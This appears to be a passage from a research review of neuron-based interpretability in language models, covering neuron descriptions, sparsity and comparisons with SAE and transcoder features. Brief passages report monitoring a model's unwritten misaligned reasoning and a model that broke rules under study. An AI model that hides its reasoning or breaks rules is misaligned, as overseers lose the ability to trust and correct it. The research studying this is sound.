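Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's activations into "modes", based on which earlier neurons cause them and which later neurons use the output. Most neurons had a single mode, or one with far more effect than the others. But a neuron for Colorado also has a rare mode for "tornado". The two words share an ending, which may explain this. A label that mentions only Colorado would be right nearly every time but wrong when the neuron responds to "tornado", so a label that is usually right can still be wrong on a particular prompt.

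AI agents then wrote descriptions of the neurons, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- **Detection.** A language model used the description to predict whether a neuron would be active in a passage, with 95% accuracy against random text.
- **Simulation.** A language model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these predictions in place of an ablated neuron repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired.
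- **Writing.** Text written from the description activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is the weakest of these, because random text is an easy contrast. The description "western US states" might do well for the Colorado neuron even if the neuron were never active on Utah. The simulation test is more demanding and more relevant here, because its score depends on the model's own predictions and would fall if the description got the strength or timing wrong.

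Shone and Dunlap tested three older objections to neurons, partly by switching neurons off and partly by moving their outputs to other layers. The first objection is that neurons mix concepts. In about 1% or less of the cases sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. The "John" neuron adds one name in two unrelated contexts, so it doesn't count as mixing concepts in this sense. The figure is therefore compatible with the older finding that unrelated texts activate the same neuron.

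Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers. This weakens another objection, that neurons are hard to compare across layers because a concept's representation changes from one layer to the next.

Facts are spread over many neurons, in that researchers usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong. But most of these neurons represented something related to the fact. Researchers therefore need to ablate them in groups.

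In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their activating passages, automatic descriptions and J-lens readouts, without using labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than trained classifiers. Steering with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained steering methods.

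That is much better than the typical SAE feature did in *AxBench*, but a fair comparison would also use SAE features selected for their effect on what the model writes.

Learned features and neurons also overlap. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* examined 13 public transcoders and found that many of their features closely match a single neuron, both in what activates them and in what they output. In the late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these features accounted for 58–83% of all feature activations. They were also the most likely to reappear when training started from different random values.

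### How far the neuron results reach

The same study found that individual neurons rarely represent specific phrases, which matters for names. Neurons did at least as well as transcoders on the 113 probing tasks in all eight comparisons. But for 1,500 specific two-word phrases, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the phrase 75.6% of the time, compared with close to zero for neurons. The neurons still separated texts with and without the phrase almost perfectly, with an average AUROC of 0.988. They were presumably responding to something broader or to one of the words, so a high AUROC did not show that a neuron represented the phrase itself. In Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the text that most strongly activated the chosen neuron contained the phrase 20.1% of the time.

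*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) questions how sparse the neurons are. It measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. Across the Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as size increased.

| Dense model family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
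|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Nobody could read an explanation with 286,000 parts, but this is a smaller problem when the question is how a model reached one answer. Explaining why the model preferred one word to another takes far fewer neurons than preserving every aspect of its prediction. On the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues had to consider only 257 neurons.

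The 92.2% figure also excludes the Qwen model's shared expert, which is always on, unlike the experts the model selects for each token. Tigges and colleagues left this shared expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included it, the same rule kept about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together reduced this to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the model assigns tokens to experts. inneratom-ai has not yet checked this in the model Tigges and colleagues used.

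The choice of text may matter as much as the choice of model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire's results are based on, since an explanation is most useful when it predicts what a model does in unfamiliar situations. testingthewaters suggests trying nonsense, attempts to get around a model's safety training, system prompts, and patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt. The worry is reasonable, since a BERT neuron seemed to respond to song titles in one dataset but not in another.

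The post also says that nobody knows whether the findings hold for commercial models with secret architectures, but that at least some probably do. Cammarata reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, so size alone is unlikely to prevent the findings from carrying over. Still, most of the field's evidence about named people and unsafe actions comes from Claude models, while the public neuron studies cover open models.

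Small models provide some counterexamples. *DUNE* (2026) describes three neurons in the 270-million-parameter version of Gemma 3, one of which responds to both mathematical notation and everyday prose. That neuron's description still scored 0.93 out of 1. These examples are about what activates the neurons, so each neuron might still add a single recognisable thing.

Neurons also need the same controls as features. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotions.

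Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much to establish learned features, now gives less priority to breaking models down completely into parts. Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team has turned to more immediate safety work, such as finding the causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring for misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't write down. For that work, whether a tool answers the question at hand may matter more than which unit is best in general.

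### People, places and code with neurons as the unit

Using neurons instead of SAE features would avoid some of the difficulties with those features. A model's neurons are fixed once its training ends, so they do not split or absorb one another when a larger SAE is trained, and they do not change between SAE training runs. However, an inactive neuron is still only weak evidence that a concept is absent, because other neurons may represent it.

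These results make it harder to defend the claim that a model has one unit per person. Some famous names seem to have their own neuron, as Trump does, but the results for two-word phrases suggest that most full names do not. Suppose that removing the "John" neuron made Llama stop naming John as the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron would count as used on that prompt, but this would not show that the model had recalled anything about the evangelist, because the same neuron also helps to name a password cracker. Some other part of the model would have identified the right John.

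Using neurons instead of learned features hardly changes the evidence about Dallas. Researchers found much the same groups of units for Texas and for capitals in Llama's neurons as in Haiku's transcoder features. Neurons don't do better on other facts about places. In GPT-2, they separated a city's country from its continent about as badly as the best SAE did, and latitude and longitude may also be spread over many neurons.

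The detection results concern harmful text, not code vulnerabilities such as a missing length check. Neurons would have to pass the same matched-pair test as features. Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to forget hazardous facts about cybersecurity and found that most of the methods seemed to hide the facts rather than remove them. A wrong answer from such a model is therefore poor evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

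Describing units by what they add could help most with the features that were active when Claude Mythos Preview broke rules. One was labelled "policy violation" because of the text that activates it, but steering with such features sometimes encouraged the misconduct and sometimes led to a refusal. A J-lens readout of the feature's direction might show whether it usually pushes the model towards the forbidden action, towards declining, or towards both. Researchers could then test that prediction by removing the feature when the model decides what to do.
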